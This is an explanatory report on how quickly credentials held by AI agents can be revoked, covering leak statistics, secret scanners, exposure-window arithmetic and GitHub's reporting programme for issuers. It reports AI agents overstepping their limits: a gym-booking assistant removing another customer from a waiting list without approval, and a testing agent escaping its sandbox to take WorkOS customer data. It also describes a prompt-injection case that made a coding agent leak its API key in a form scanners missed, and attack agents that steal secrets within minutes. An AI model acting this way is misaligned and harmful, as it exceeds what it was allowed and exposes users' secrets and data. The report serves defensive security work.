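# Fast revocation of credentials held by autonomous AI agents

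## Credentials, AI agents and what revocation means

A credential is data that proves to a service that its holder may act. Revoking a credential means declaring it invalid before its planned expiry, which can be done by the organisation or server that created it, called the issuer. Administrators have long revoked the passwords of departing employees and the keys of servers that attackers had entered. AI agents are a newer kind of holder, and they use credentials to read data, change code and spend money, often with nobody watching each step. When an agent's credential leaks, or the agent does damage with it, the harm depends heavily on how long it takes to make the credential stop working.

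*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, defines agents as systems that can make decisions and act towards complex goals with limited human supervision. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, counts software as an agent if it acts on decisions a model makes as it runs, which excludes chatbots that only produce text. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by six cyber security agencies from five countries, lists an agent's usual parts: a language model, external tools, data sources, a memory and some means of planning. Some agents also start other agents, called sub-agents, to do part of the work.

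### What a coding agent holds

Suppose a developer runs a coding agent on a laptop and asks it to fix a failing test and deploy the corrected program. The agent sends the code to a model company's language model, along with a model API key that identifies the account to bill. It downloads the project and uploads its changes using a repository token from the site that hosts the code. To deploy the program, it takes on a cloud role, which is a named set of permissions at a cloud provider, and the provider gives it temporary keys with those permissions. These credentials come from three issuers, so a developer who wants to cut off all the agent's access has to do so at each one.

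These credentials are often stored in ordinary places. Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, keeps its login in the encrypted Keychain on a Mac. On Linux and Windows it uses a file called .credentials.json, which by default only the user's own account can open. A user can also supply an API key through an environment variable, a named value that programs started from the same terminal can read. *Claude Code Stores OAuth Tokens in Plaintext*, from SecretSpec, which makes a tool for handling secrets, reports that after the agent was connected to several remote tool servers, the Linux file contained unencrypted access tokens for those servers. The file's permissions keep out other users of the machine, but not a malicious program running under the developer's own account.

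OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, can keep its tokens in a similar file, auth.json. OpenAI's *Maintain Codex account auth in CI/CD (advanced)* tells users to treat that file like a password, and also explains how to copy it to an automated build server, which puts a working copy on a second machine. Fisher and Galluzzo observe in NIST's *Back to the Future* that people often leave keys and tokens unprotected in configuration files, markdown files and logs. The next section covers how often such copies reach strangers.

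### Types of credential

A credential's type largely determines how quickly its issuer can withdraw it. Several of the types below come from OAuth, a standard that lets users authorise an application without giving it their password. An authorization server issues OAuth tokens, and other services accept them.

- An API key is a secret string that a service gives to an account and that a program sends with its requests. Many API keys have no expiry date and open everything the account can reach.
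- A client secret is a password for an application. The application sends it to the authorization server to prove which application it is.
- An access token is a string that the authorization server issues for stated purposes and usually for a limited time. The application presents it to the service it wants to use.
- A refresh token is a longer-lived string that the application exchanges at the authorization server for a new access token. Codex, for instance, renews its tokens before a run if the last renewal is more than about eight days old.
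- A certificate is a signed statement that ties a public key to the name of a person, machine or program. The certificate itself is no secret. Its holder proves its identity with the matching private key, and that key is the part that can leak.

A bearer token works for whoever presents it. Most access tokens are bearer tokens, and API keys work the same way. A program can use a proof-of-possession token only together with a private key, so a thief who copies the token from a log cannot use it. However, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, that possession of the key does not prove that the model chose the action for a purpose anyone authorised.

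A self-contained token is a signed token that a service can check without contacting the issuer. The service verifies only the signature and the expiry date, so it can accept a revoked token until the token expires. According to *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026), revocation is extremely hard or even impossible if the receiver checks everything offline, but consulting an online service makes every transaction take longer.

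### Revocation and related measures

A credential expires automatically on a date the issuer set in advance. Revoking it means deliberately invalidating it before that date. Deleting a credential from a laptop does not revoke it, since any other copy still works.

Rotation means issuing a new credential and retiring the old one. Operators under pressure sometimes do only the first step, which gets the agent working again but leaves the leaked credential valid.

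Quarantine disables only some of what a credential can do. A cloud provider might still accept a suspect key for reading files but reject it for starting new servers. *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (2026) describes a control system that handles both suspension and revocation, in which an operator can suspend one class of action or one path of execution. Quarantine spares legitimate work that depends on the same key, but a thief can also still do whatever it permits.

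Cancelling a task does not revoke the credential it uses. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) sets out what an operator can conclude from each kind of stop. An acknowledged cancellation shows that the system running the task accepted the request or tried to act on it. In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the most widely adopted standard for connecting agents to tools, cancellation is cooperative, so work already under way may still finish. A process exit shows only that the one process ended. Revoking a token means that services should no longer accept it, subject to the issuer's rules, but it does not show whether other credentials derived from that token still work or whether jobs that a service accepted earlier will still run. A queued job may therefore run even after an operator has taken all three steps, a problem covered in the section on kill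 switches.

De-provisioning, South's term for removing the agent's identity itself, goes further than all of these. After an issuer revokes an agent's credentials, the agent may still have its registration and its trust relationships with other services, and South regards these as a dormant threat. Surapani and colleagues want to keep the record for auditors, so they distinguish suspended agents from retired ones and delete neither.

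### Two emergencies

One reason an operator may need to revoke an agent's credential is theft, in which an outsider obtains the credential and acts as the agent. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies trace such thefts to keys that organisations protect poorly, share among several agents or never change.

The other is an agent's misuse of a credential that never leaked. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to a small case reported by ABC News. While carrying out its user's request, an AI assistant altered bookings in an Australian gym's system to reserve classes beyond the permitted timeframe. It also removed another customer from a waiting list, which the user had not explicitly approved and the assistant could not reverse.

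Prompt injection resembles both theft and misuse. An attacker hides instructions in a web page or an email, and the agent reads them and acts on them with its own credentials. The attacker never holds the credential, so for revocation purposes this counts as misuse.

Theft and misuse need different revocation triggers because they leave different traces. A stolen key often turns up as a recognisable string somewhere it should not be, such as public code, which a scanner can search. Requests from an unfamiliar network address are another sign of theft. A misbehaving agent leaves neither trace, because its requests come from the usual machine, carry the right credential and stay within the permissions the operator granted. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners illustrate this with a hypothetical procurement agent. An attacker who has compromised one of the agent's tools uses its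 privileges to change contracts and approve payments. Because every action runs under a trusted identity, the audit logs look legitimate and the attack is detected late.

The trigger for revoking a misused credential therefore has to come from the agent's behaviour. The agencies recommend monitors that compare an agent's stated intentions with its actions, and rules that automatically restrict its permissions when it does something unexpected. Surapani and colleagues also list changes around the agent as grounds for revocation, including a new model or prompt, a removed tool, a poisoned memory and a cancelled task. All these signals are weaker evidence than a key on a public web page. An unusual request may be what the task required, so an operator who revokes credentials after every anomaly will stop a good deal of useful work.

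Theft and misuse also need different remedies. Rotating a stolen credential disables the thief's copy and gives the agent a new key so it can resume work. Rotation doesn't help when the agent itself misused the credential, because the same agent receives the new key.

### The exposure window

The exposure window is the time from the leak or the misbehaviour to the moment when every service refuses the credential. It is a sum of five terms:

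exposure window = time to detect + time to report + time to decide + time to invalidate + time to propagate

Detection lasts from the leak until a person or program notices it. Reporting informs a person or system that can revoke the credential. In a theft, the finder may be a stranger who has to contact the issuer, while in a case of misuse the report may be an internal alert. The decision takes time because somebody has to accept that revocation might break working systems. Invalidation is the change in the issuer's own records. Propagation lasts until every service that accepts the credential has received that change.

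The numbers in this table are invented, in minutes, for a leaked key that a person must evaluate before revoking it.

| Step | Starting case | Propagation ten times faster | Detection twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | 360 | 360 | 180 |
| Report | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Decide | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Invalidate | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Propagate | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Exposure window | 461 | 452 | 281 |

Making propagation ten times faster shortens the window by 2 per cent, while halving the detection time shortens it by 39 per cent. An engineer who works only on propagation may therefore report a large improvement that barely helps the victim.

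Faster propagation matters more when software handles the early steps. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a monitor notices misuse within one minute and revokes the credential without asking anyone, so reporting and deciding take no time. If invalidation takes one minute and propagation takes ten, the window is 12 minutes. Cutting propagation to one minute shortens the window to 3 minutes. An agent sending five requests a second would send 3,600 requests in the longer window and 900 in the shorter one.

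Expiry limits how long a thief can use a stolen access token, however slowly everyone responds. If the token has five minutes left, it stops working after five minutes. This limit no longer applies if the thief also took the refresh token, which can be used to get new access tokens until it expires or the issuer revokes it.

### What agents change

Little of this is specific to AI. Companies have long used service accounts, which are identities for programs. The weaknesses of current agent deployments have troubled identity management for decades, according to Fisher and Galluzzo at NIST, but agents make four of them worse.

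The most obvious difficulty in revoking an agent's credentials is the agent's speed. South gives the example of a marketing agent that turns a single instruction to reallocate an advertising budget into hundreds of API calls within seconds. No person can read an alert and decide whether to revoke the credential in that time. South concludes that a time limit alone is poorly suited to such agents and proposes credentials that permit only a fixed number of operations, which would limit the damage even when revocation comes late.

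The number of identities grows too. South expects that one user could have dozens of agents making thousands of decisions a day, and many agents exist only for the length of a task. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend a separate identity with its own keys for each agent, and a register of all agents. This gives the operator many more credentials to track, but lets it stop one agent without affecting the others. The common shortcut is to give the agent a person's own login, but then revoking it locks out the person as well. Surapani and colleagues also warn of "shadow agents" that nobody registered. If one attacks a service, the service may receive only a generic key that doesn't identify whose agent it is.

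When an agent delegates authority to sub-agents, they act with credentials that the operator cannot see. According to South, if a user revokes the main agent's access, there is no clear and immediate way to extend that revocation down a chain of self-contained tokens, which sub-agents may already have passed on.

Agents also choose their actions at run time. A conventional service account runs a stable program against known resources, so its owner can say in advance what normal use looks like. An agent picks from whatever tools it can find, and one study that Surapani and colleagues cite counted 177,436 agent tools in public MCP repositories, created between November 2024 and February 2026. A new tool can widen an agent's reach without any change to the agent's code. This makes abnormal behaviour harder to define and slows the detection of misuse. An agent's freedom to choose its actions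 can also undermine a successful revocation. NIST warns that agents pursuing a goal may find orphaned credentials, which are working keys that nobody manages, and use them to gain further access. If an operator revokes the coding agent's repository token but leaves the agent running, the agent may be able to carry on using a forgotten key in a configuration file.

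## How often credentials leak, how soon they are found and how soon they are used

Many credentials become public through code. A developer puts a key into a program to get it working, saves the change as a commit, and uploads the commit to GitHub, the largest site for hosting code. If the repository is public, anyone can read the key. Deleting the key in a later commit does not hide it, because the repository's history keeps the earlier version.

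### Counts of leaked credentials

The most detailed recent count is in *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (March 2026) by GitGuardian, which sells tools that detect leaked credentials. GitGuardian scanned public GitHub commits made in 2025 and found 28.65 million new secrets, or about 78,000 a day. It uses "secrets" to mean credentials such as passwords, API keys, tokens and private keys. The total was 34 per cent higher than in 2024, the largest yearly rise in a series that starts in 2021.

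GitHub's growth is enough to explain the rise. Public commits increased by 43 per cent in the same year, to 1.94 billion, so secrets per commit fell by about 6 per cent. GitGuardian thinks GitHub has helped keep that rate down by blocking uploads that contain a recognisable key.

GitGuardian sells secret detection, so it benefits from a high count, and that count depends on its choice of detectors, its definition of a secret and its treatment of duplicates. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026), an analysis of how agents handle API keys, calls GitGuardian's figure for 2024 "a vendor measurement, not a census". GitGuardian originally reported 23.77 million secrets for 2024, but its later figure of 28.65 million, a 34 per cent rise, implies only about 21.4 million for that year. In between, it improved its filter for false alarms and reprocessed its data back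 to 2021, which probably accounts for the difference of about 2.4 million. GitHub's own count for 2024 was 39 million secret leaks, nearly twice GitGuardian's revised figure.

Academic researchers do not sell scanners, as some companies that publish leak figures do, but their studies have been narrower. *How Bad Can It Git*, a 2019 study now mainly of historical interest, followed live public commits for almost six months and searched a snapshot of 13 per cent of open-source repositories. It looked only for private key files and distinctively formatted keys from 11 major platforms, with samples checked by hand, and found leaks in more than 100,000 repositories. GitGuardian's figures for 2024 imply about 3.2 million affected repositories, but they cover many more types of secret.

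A newer academic count shows how a lightly filtered scan can inflate the total. *Revisiting Third-Party Library Detection* (2025) applied Gitleaks, a free scanner, to open-source Android projects. The scanner flagged 829,580 secrets in 682 projects, or 19.2 per cent of those scanned. That averages more than 1,200 secrets per affected project, and 97 per cent of the secrets were generic API keys, so much of the total is probably repeated or harmless text. Both academic studies suggest that leaks are common, but neither can confirm a figure like 28.65 million.

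A leaked credential is useful to a thief only if it still works. *500,000 Active Credentials Left Exposed on GitHub* (Arghire, 2026) reported more than 500,000 credentials in public repositories that worked when they were checked. GitGuardian's figure of 28.65 million is instead the number of new secrets in one year, many of which may never have worked or may have stopped working since.

### Keys for AI services and agent tools

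GitGuardian attributed 1,275,105 of the leaked secrets from 2025 to AI services, 81 per cent more than the year before. These included 113,000 keys for DeepSeek, a Chinese AI model company. Eight of the ten fastest-growing types of leaked secret belonged to AI services. Leaks grew especially fast for services used alongside a model, such as web search for agents. Leaks of Brave Search keys, for example, rose more than thirteenfold.

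Some of the 81 per cent rise may come from better labelling. GitGuardian added 105 detectors during 2025, many of them for AI services, and it acknowledges that it now names the provider for some secrets it would earlier have filed as generic. When that provider is an AI service, the change raises the count of AI leaks even if developers leaked no more than before.

The keys most closely tied to agents are those in configuration files for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which tell an agent which tool servers to use and often contain the keys for them. GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in MCP-related files on public GitHub in 2025, and confirmed that 2,117 of them (8.8 per cent) worked when it found them.

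Some of the other 21,891 may have been examples or keys that their owners had already revoked, but GitGuardian cannot test many types of secret, so 2,117 is better read as a minimum. The harm a working key could do varies a lot. A thief can run up a bill with a search service's key, while a database connection string can let a stranger read or change the data. GitGuardian partly blames setup guides, because the instructions for several popular tool servers show the user's key typed directly into the file.

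Leaks also happen at the companies that host agent tools, including two that a scanner of public code would not have found. GitGuardian's researchers found a flaw in Smithery, a registry of MCP servers, that exposed a token with far too many permissions. An attacker could have used the token to run code on more than 3,000 hosted servers and reach the keys of thousands of customers. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* reports that in June 2024 the AI platform Hugging Face disclosed unauthorised access to its store of customers' secrets and told affected users to rotate them.

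### Whether coding agents leak more

GitGuardian reports that 3.2 per cent of commits made with Claude Code in 2025 leaked a secret, against 1.5 per cent of all public commits. It identified the Claude Code commits by a line in the commit's description that credits Claude as co-author. Anybody can delete that line before uploading, so the 3.2 per cent figure leaves out an unknown number of commits made with Claude Code.

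GitGuardian's percentages are doubtful. Its baseline seems to be the number of secrets divided by the number of commits, since 28.65 million secrets in 1.94 billion commits is 1.5 per hundred. If so, a commit with five keys counts five times, and fewer than 1.5 per cent of commits leaked anything. GitGuardian's figures for Claude Code are also inconsistent. The monthly rate peaked in August at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits and fell to 13 by December, about the same as for human commits. The yearly average is 32 per 1,000, but an average cannot be higher than the worst month, so GitGuardian must have calculated the monthly and yearly rates differently.

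Even if the gap is real, the agent may not have caused it. From April onwards, Claude Code commits contained about twice as many lines as other commits, so twice the leaks would be roughly the same rate per line. GitGuardian also notes that 54 per cent of GitHub's active developers made their first commit in 2025. If beginners are more likely to use a coding agent, their inexperience could explain the gap. Developers may also use the agent more often on projects that need more keys, such as programs that call several AI services. To separate these causes, a researcher would have to give similar developers the same tasks and decide at random who uses the agent.

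GitGuardian links the fall in the leak rate after August to the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September. But the rate was already dropping before the release, and the users were changing fast, as Claude Code's monthly public commits rose from 22 in January to 2.16 million in December. GitGuardian also warns against treating the gap as a simple failure of the tool, since a developer decides what to accept and upload. Commits marked as Claude Code's accounted for only 0.9 per cent of all the secrets GitGuardian found that year.

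### Old keys that still work

GitGuardian also retests keys it found in earlier years. Of the secrets it had confirmed as working in 2022, nearly 70 per cent still worked in January 2025 and over 64 per cent in January 2026. One heading in its report extends this finding to all "secrets leaked in 2022", but the data don't support that, because the sample contains only secrets that passed an automatic check in 2022. It leaves out types of key that GitGuardian could not test and keys that somebody had disabled before the check. Leaving out the disabled keys makes the survival rate look higher than it would be for leaked keys in general.

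More than half of the keys in the sample had an exposure window of at least three years. Between the last two tests, only about one in twelve of the surviving keys stopped working. If that pace continued, half of the remaining keys would still work almost eight years later. GitGuardian had found all of these keys in 2022, so slow detection does not explain the delay. The section on rotation explains why owners leave them in place.

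*Hundreds of Leaked GitHub App Keys Still Authenticate* (Mascellino, 2026) describes 474 leaked private keys that GitHub still accepted when GitGuardian tried them. They belonged to GitHub Apps, which are programs with their own access to repositories, and some had administrator rights.

### A leak through an agent

A credential can also leak while an agent is working. Microsoft's *Securing CI/CD in an agentic world* (June 2026) concerns the Claude Code GitHub Action, a version of the coding agent that runs on a temporary build server. It can start automatically when someone reports a problem or proposes a change to the code, and in a public repository that person may be a stranger. The server often holds a model API key and a repository token, and sometimes cloud credentials.

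Microsoft's researchers found that hidden instructions in such a report could lead the agent to read the model API key and pass it on. Unlike the cases of prompt injection described earlier, this one gives the attacker the credential itself. Anthropic had already kept credentials away from the commands the agent ran, but the agent's tool for reading files lacked the same protection. Microsoft reported the flaw on 29 April 2026, and Anthropic fixed it on 5 May, in version 2.1.128, by blocking access to the files that exposed the key.

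The researchers demonstrated the leak in their own laboratory and did not report a theft from a real project, but they began looking because they had seen people try hidden instructions on AI workflows from several vendors in public repositories. Anthropic's update prevents future leaks by this route, but it cannot invalidate a key that has already leaked. An operator who ran the older version on text from strangers would have to rotate the keys on that server to be safe.

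Microsoft recommends that no AI workflow combine untrusted input, access to secrets and the ability to change things or communicate externally. It also advises operators to create a separate key for each workflow.

### How scanners recognise a credential

A scanner searches text for strings that resemble credentials. Credentials with a known prefix are the easiest to find. If a company called Acme starts every key with "acme_live_" and follows it with 32 letters and digits, a scanner can search for exactly that pattern and will rarely be wrong. Some issuers also calculate the last few characters of a key from the rest, so a scanner can repeat the calculation and reject lookalikes. In February 2024, GitHub's scanner covered more than 200 types of token from over 180 providers, according to the company's *Keeping secrets out of public repositories* (2024). Detectors for specific services produced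 55 per cent of GitGuardian's findings in 2025.

The remaining 45 per cent were generic secrets, such as passwords and private tokens in no standard format. For these, scanners often measure how random a string looks. The usual measure is Shannon entropy, which gives a number of bits per character:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the string's characters that are the i-th distinct character. In a string of 16 different characters, each has a share of 1/16 and the entropy is 4 bits per character, the maximum for that length. "databasepassword" also has 16 characters but repeats several of them, so its entropy is about 3.1 bits per character.

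A scanner that flags every string with an entropy above 3.5 will catch the random key but miss "databasepassword", even if that is the real password. It will probably also flag the 40-character fingerprint that version-control software gives each commit, which has an entropy of about 3.7 but does not grant access to anything. Scanners therefore also check the context, such as whether the string follows a word like "password". GitGuardian adds a machine-learning filter to discard harmless lookalikes, and accepts that it will discard a few real secrets too.

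The scanner then tests the suspected key by sending the issuer a harmless request with it and checking whether the issuer accepts it. GitGuardian used this method to confirm that 2,117 of the MCP secrets worked. Private keys for certificates need a different test because there may be no obvious service to try them on. GitGuardian and Google compared a million leaked private keys with public certificate logs and found that about 45,000 (4.5 per cent) belonged to trusted certificates. Of the matching certificates, 2,600 were still valid in September 2025.

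All of these methods normally run after a commit has become public. GitHub can also scan during the upload and refuse a commit that contains a recognised credential, a feature it calls push protection. GitHub's *Secret leakage risks* recommends turning it on for generic keys as well as known formats. A blocked credential never reaches GitHub, so it has no exposure window there. GitHub made push protection the default for public repositories in 2024 and reported a year later that it had blocked millions of secrets.

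### What scanners miss

Push protection depends heavily on recognizing key formats, and new services appear faster than GitHub can add theirs. GitGuardian attributes the frequent leaks of keys from young AI companies to this lag, with DeepSeek as its main example. Arghire reports that roughly 200,000 of the 500,000 active credentials became public after GitHub switched on push protection by default. Many working keys therefore still reach public repositories, but these figures don't give a failure rate because they leave out the uploads that GitHub blocked.

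Validity checks can miss dangerous secrets, such as a password for a private server that no outside scanner can try. Among the open cases of its business customers, GitGuardian counted 1.3 million secrets that it could not test, and rated 17,000 of them critical and another 80,000 high-risk. It estimates that a security team that deals only with confirmed keys would overlook 46 per cent of the critical secrets. The exact share deserves some caution, because GitGuardian uses its own scoring system to decide what is critical and sells the product that does the scoring.

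Many credentials leak outside public code. In GitGuardian's data for 2025, 32.2 per cent of internal repositories contained at least one secret, compared with 5.6 per cent of public ones, and 28 per cent of incidents involved only chat messages, support tickets and similar places. People paste keys there when trying to fix something quickly. *Introducing Agentic Secret Finder* (Chen, 2026), which announces a Microsoft product for finding such secrets, lists emails, documents and screenshots among the places where pattern matching struggles. A key in an internal chat is hidden from the public, but anyone who breaks into the chat, or any agent with permission to read it, can obtain the key.

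Credentials can also be stolen from developers' machines and build servers. In late 2025 a malicious program called Shai-Hulud 2 spread through software packages and collected credentials from the computers that installed them. GitGuardian analysed the stolen data from 6,943 machines, 59 per cent of which were build servers, and found 33,185 different secrets. At least 3,760 of them still worked. On average, each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine. A scanner that checks only public repositories would have found these secrets only after the theft, if at all.

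A credential can also leak in a form that no scanning pattern matches. In Microsoft's test of the Claude Code GitHub Action, the agent output the key in a slightly altered form that GitHub's scanner did not recognise, and the attacker could easily restore the original. This weakness in scanning is a particular problem with agents because a language model can rewrite text in any way an attacker asks.

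### From the leak to the alert

Detecting a recognisable key in a public commit should take very little time. GitGuardian monitors public commits continuously and emails the author when it finds a secret. It calls these emails immediate, and GitHub also describes its monitoring as continuous in its documentation. Both descriptions are plausible, but neither GitGuardian's report nor GitHub's documentation gives a figure for how long detection takes, which is needed to calculate the exposure window.

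GitGuardian sent 2.5 million of these emails in 2025, about one for every eleven secrets it found. One email may cover several secrets, so probably more than one in eleven leaks led to a warning. After the study of private keys, GitGuardian sent more than 4,000 warnings to 600 organisations, but fewer than 10 per cent responded. The certificates stopped being valid only after the researchers contacted the authorities that had issued them, an approach covered in the next section.

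Detecting an agent's misuse of its own credential takes longer, because there is no leaked string to find. *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (Zorz, 2026) reports that a security researcher was testing an AI agent when it left its isolated environment and took customer data from an internal sales application at WorkOS, which provides tools for developers. The researcher had not intended this and later deleted the data. WorkOS admitted that it had been slow to notice the unauthorised requests, and afterwards rotated the credentials of the services connected to its internal tools.

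### From the leak to the first use

A researcher can measure how soon thieves try a leaked credential by planting a decoy key. The researcher creates a credential that opens nothing of value, posts it in a public place at a recorded time, and waits for someone to try it. This measures the delay from the moment of the leak, which is rarely possible in a real theft. The delay depends on where the key is posted and what type of key it is. A cloud key lets a thief rent computers at the victim's expense, so it is likely to attract attention sooner than a key for a little-known service.

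*IssueGuard* (2026), about a tool that warns people before they post credentials in problem reports, cites an older news story headlined "Cryptojackers steal AWS credentials from GitHub in 5 minutes". Cryptojackers use other people's computers to generate cryptocurrency, and AWS is Amazon's cloud service. The figure covers one group of thieves and one kind of key, so it is weak evidence of how soon thieves take an average leaked credential, but it does show that some thieves were quick before the current attack agents appeared.

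GitGuardian researchers also planted nine credentials in a simulated GitHub repository, some in configuration files and others in old commits or on side branches. They then gave the repository to an attack agent that had no dedicated scanner. Some prompts asked it to look for secrets, while others asked only for a general assessment of the repository's security. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke* (2026), a sponsored article by a GitGuardian employee, concludes that being able to run commands and fetch web pages was enough to find leaked secrets. The test did not measure time to theft, and because the repository was simulated, it cannot show how long a real key would have survived in public.

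### Five minutes from search to theft

The agent in that test and the one that entered WorkOS were both versions of ARTEX. ARTEX is an open-source program for penetration testing, which means looking for weaknesses in a system by attacking it with its owner's permission. A user sets a goal in ordinary language, and AI agents plan and carry out the steps. Its developer published it on GitHub on 26 July 2026, and by August attackers were using it too. The developer withdrew the code in October, but copies remained in circulation.

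On 5 November, Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) described how attackers were using ARTEX to search GitHub for the secrets of OAuth applications. In one case, the agent found an application's client secret in a public repository and used it to sign in to Microsoft's identity service as that application. Five minutes after the search began, the agent was taking data from a key vault, a cloud service for storing credentials. Help Net Security reports that a batch of the agent's requests to the vault failed at first, but the agent corrected them and succeeded about 28 seconds later without human help.

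The five minutes run from the start of the search, and the client secret may have been public for days or years by then. The case therefore shows how quickly an agent can use a key once it starts looking, not how long a leaked key stays undiscovered. Jones (2026), in *Hackers enlist Artex to scan GitHub repositories for exposed secrets*, adds that Microsoft saw one internet address using stolen but still valid application credentials from 28 October. Revoking the secret at any time before the search would have prevented this theft, but an owner who first learned of the problem from the sign-in would have had less than five minutes to stop it.

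Suppose an attacker's agent searches for leaked keys every T minutes and finds each new key in the first search after it leaks. A key that leaks at a random moment then waits T/2 minutes on average before the next search, and the theft follows five minutes later. The average time from leak to theft is therefore 35 minutes with hourly searches and 10 minutes with a search every ten minutes. These search intervals are invented, but they show why an agent that searched only once a day would gain little by acting faster after each search. Searching more often would help the attacker far more, and software makes that easy.

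According to Zorz, the attackers in this campaign took stored secrets, storage keys and keys for AI services from the vault. After such a theft, the owner has to find and revoke every credential the vault contained, not just the original client secret. An owner who revokes the client secret five minutes late may therefore have to replace dozens of keys instead of one.

Microsoft's case was one of many attacks with the same tool. On 13 November, the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) warned that various attackers had been using it since at least August against targets including banks, hospitals and government bodies. Some intrusions went from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours. That is longer than in Microsoft's case, but the task was different and often harder, since many of these attackers had to break in without a working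 key. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026), published on 25 November, names six groups that had used the tool, including Salt Typhoon and Storm-0940.

The times mentioned so far start and stop at different events:

| What happened | Clock starts | Clock stops | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitGuardian warns a commit's author | Public commit | Email sent | "Immediately", with no measured time |
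| Microsoft observes a theft with ARTEX | Agent's search | Data leaves the vault | 5 minutes |
| FBI summarises ARTEX intrusions | Initial targeting | Privileged access | Under 3 hours in some cases |
| GitGuardian retests old keys | Confirmed as working in 2022 | January 2026 | Over 64 per cent still work |

The first two rows don't show whether a warning usually arrives before a thief does, because one measures time from the commit and the other from the search. The last row makes this comparison less important, because an owner who leaves a key working for years gives a thief time to use it, even if the warning arrived within a second.

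The FBI observes that ARTEX produces a lot of conspicuous traffic, which can set off alarms during an attack, but that the attack may be over before anyone can organise a response. On 5 December the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026) extended the warning to other attack agents, which it calls "super intelligence". It lists their common signs as fast decisions, quick correction of failed requests and the use of newly discovered credentials. The 28-second recovery in Microsoft's case fits this description well. Monitoring software could suspend a credential as soon as it detects such a sequence. However, legitimate agents also correct failed requests within seconds, so the software would need further evidence of theft, such as a sign-in from an address that the application has never used.

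## How a leaked key is reported to its issuer and disabled

Someone who finds a leaked key usually cannot disable it, because only the issuer can do that. The finder has to work out who issued the key and how to contact them. GitHub has automated this for many of the keys that leak on its own site.

### GitHub's partner programme

An issuer has to join GitHub's secret scanning partner programme before any of its keys leak. GitHub's *Secret scanning partner program* asks the issuer for a name for each type of key, a regular expression (the text pattern to search for), a test account and a web address that can receive messages. GitHub uses the test account to generate sample keys, which help it reduce false matches.

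GitHub then searches public repositories and public packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript software. According to GitHub's *Secret scanning for partners*, it also searches problem reports, proposed changes, discussions, wikis and secret gists, which are unlisted pages of text that anyone with the address can open. The owner of a public repository cannot change the settings for this search.

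When GitHub finds a match, it sends a message to the issuer's address. One message can report many matches, and each match has four fields. For a leaked key from the invented company Acme, they might look like this:

| Field | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| token | The complete text that matched | acme_live_ and 32 more characters |
| type | The issuer's name for this type of key | acme_api_key |
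| url | The public page with the match (can be empty) | The address of a configuration file |
| source | The kind of place | commit |

GitHub has to send Acme the whole key because the message does not identify the customer who owns it. Acme finds the owner by looking up the key in its own records.

Acme's address is open to the internet, so anyone could send it a fake report. GitHub therefore signs each message with a private key. Acme downloads the matching public key from GitHub and uses it to check the signature against the message exactly as it arrived. If Acme's software changes the spacing first, a genuine signature will fail the check.

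Acme then tests whether the string is a working key and decides whether to revoke it, issue a new one or contact the owner. GitHub advises issuers to treat every key it reports as public and compromised, but leaves the decision to them.

### What the programme requires of issuers

GitHub's partner agreement, which took effect on 17 March (GitHub, 2026), requires an issuer's server to confirm receipt of a message within 15 seconds. This limits only the reporting step of the exposure window. The agreement sets no deadline for revocation, so an issuer could confirm receipt on time and still leave the key working for a month. GitHub also does not promise that its detection will be complete or timely.

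If an issuer misses the 15-second limit on five or more days in a month, GitHub notifies it and gives it 15 days to fix the problem. After that, GitHub may stop sending reports until the issuer complies, which would leave its customers' leaked keys unreported.

The agreement also mentions the time from GitHub's message to the issuer's completed response, which would show how well the programme works. Issuers may share this figure with GitHub but do not have to, and neither side has to publish it.

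Issuers may use the messages only to check a key, revoke or quarantine it, and notify its owner. They must not pass any of the information to another company. This matters for agents because the configuration file for an agent's tools often contains keys from several issuers. If GitHub reports one of those keys to Acme, Acme must not tell the other issuers where the file is. Those issuers will hear about their own keys only if they have also joined the programme.

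### Private repositories and other companies' keys

When GitHub finds a match in a private repository with secret scanning turned on, it alerts the repository's administrators and the person who made the commit, and they decide what to do. If scanning is off, GitHub sends no alert.

An issuer needs to know at once about a key in a public repository, because anyone on the internet can copy it. A key in a private repository is exposed only to the people and programs with access, and the repository's owner is better placed to judge whether any of them is a threat. Reporting that key to an outside company could also reveal details of confidential work, since GitHub warns partners that the messages may disclose usernames, repository names and file paths. However, the agreement has rules for data from private repositories, so it allows for such data reaching an issuer in some cases.

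GitHub leaves the revocation of other companies' keys to those companies, because it doesn't control their records and can't see what a key is used for. A string that matches an issuer's key pattern might be an example from a manual, an expired key or a key that a hospital's booking system depends on, and the issuer can tell these apart much more easily than GitHub can. Partners can choose to give GitHub's systems an address for revoking keys directly, and the partner agreement sets security rules for those that do.

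### Revoke, quarantine or notify

Buildkite, which makes software for automated build servers, automatically revokes any of its tokens that GitHub reports finding in a public repository or an npm package. It also emails the token's owner and the organisation's administrators. GitHub does the same with its own personal access tokens, which let a program act on a user's GitHub account. Automatic revocation removes the decision step from the exposure window, but a build that depends on the token fails without warning.

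AWS responds to a leaked key by attaching a quarantine policy to the key's user, a named identity inside a customer's account. AWS (2024) last edited the current policy, AWSCompromisedKeyQuarantineV3, on 16 March 2026. The security company Sysdig gives keys found in public GitHub repositories as a common case in which AWS attaches the policy automatically.

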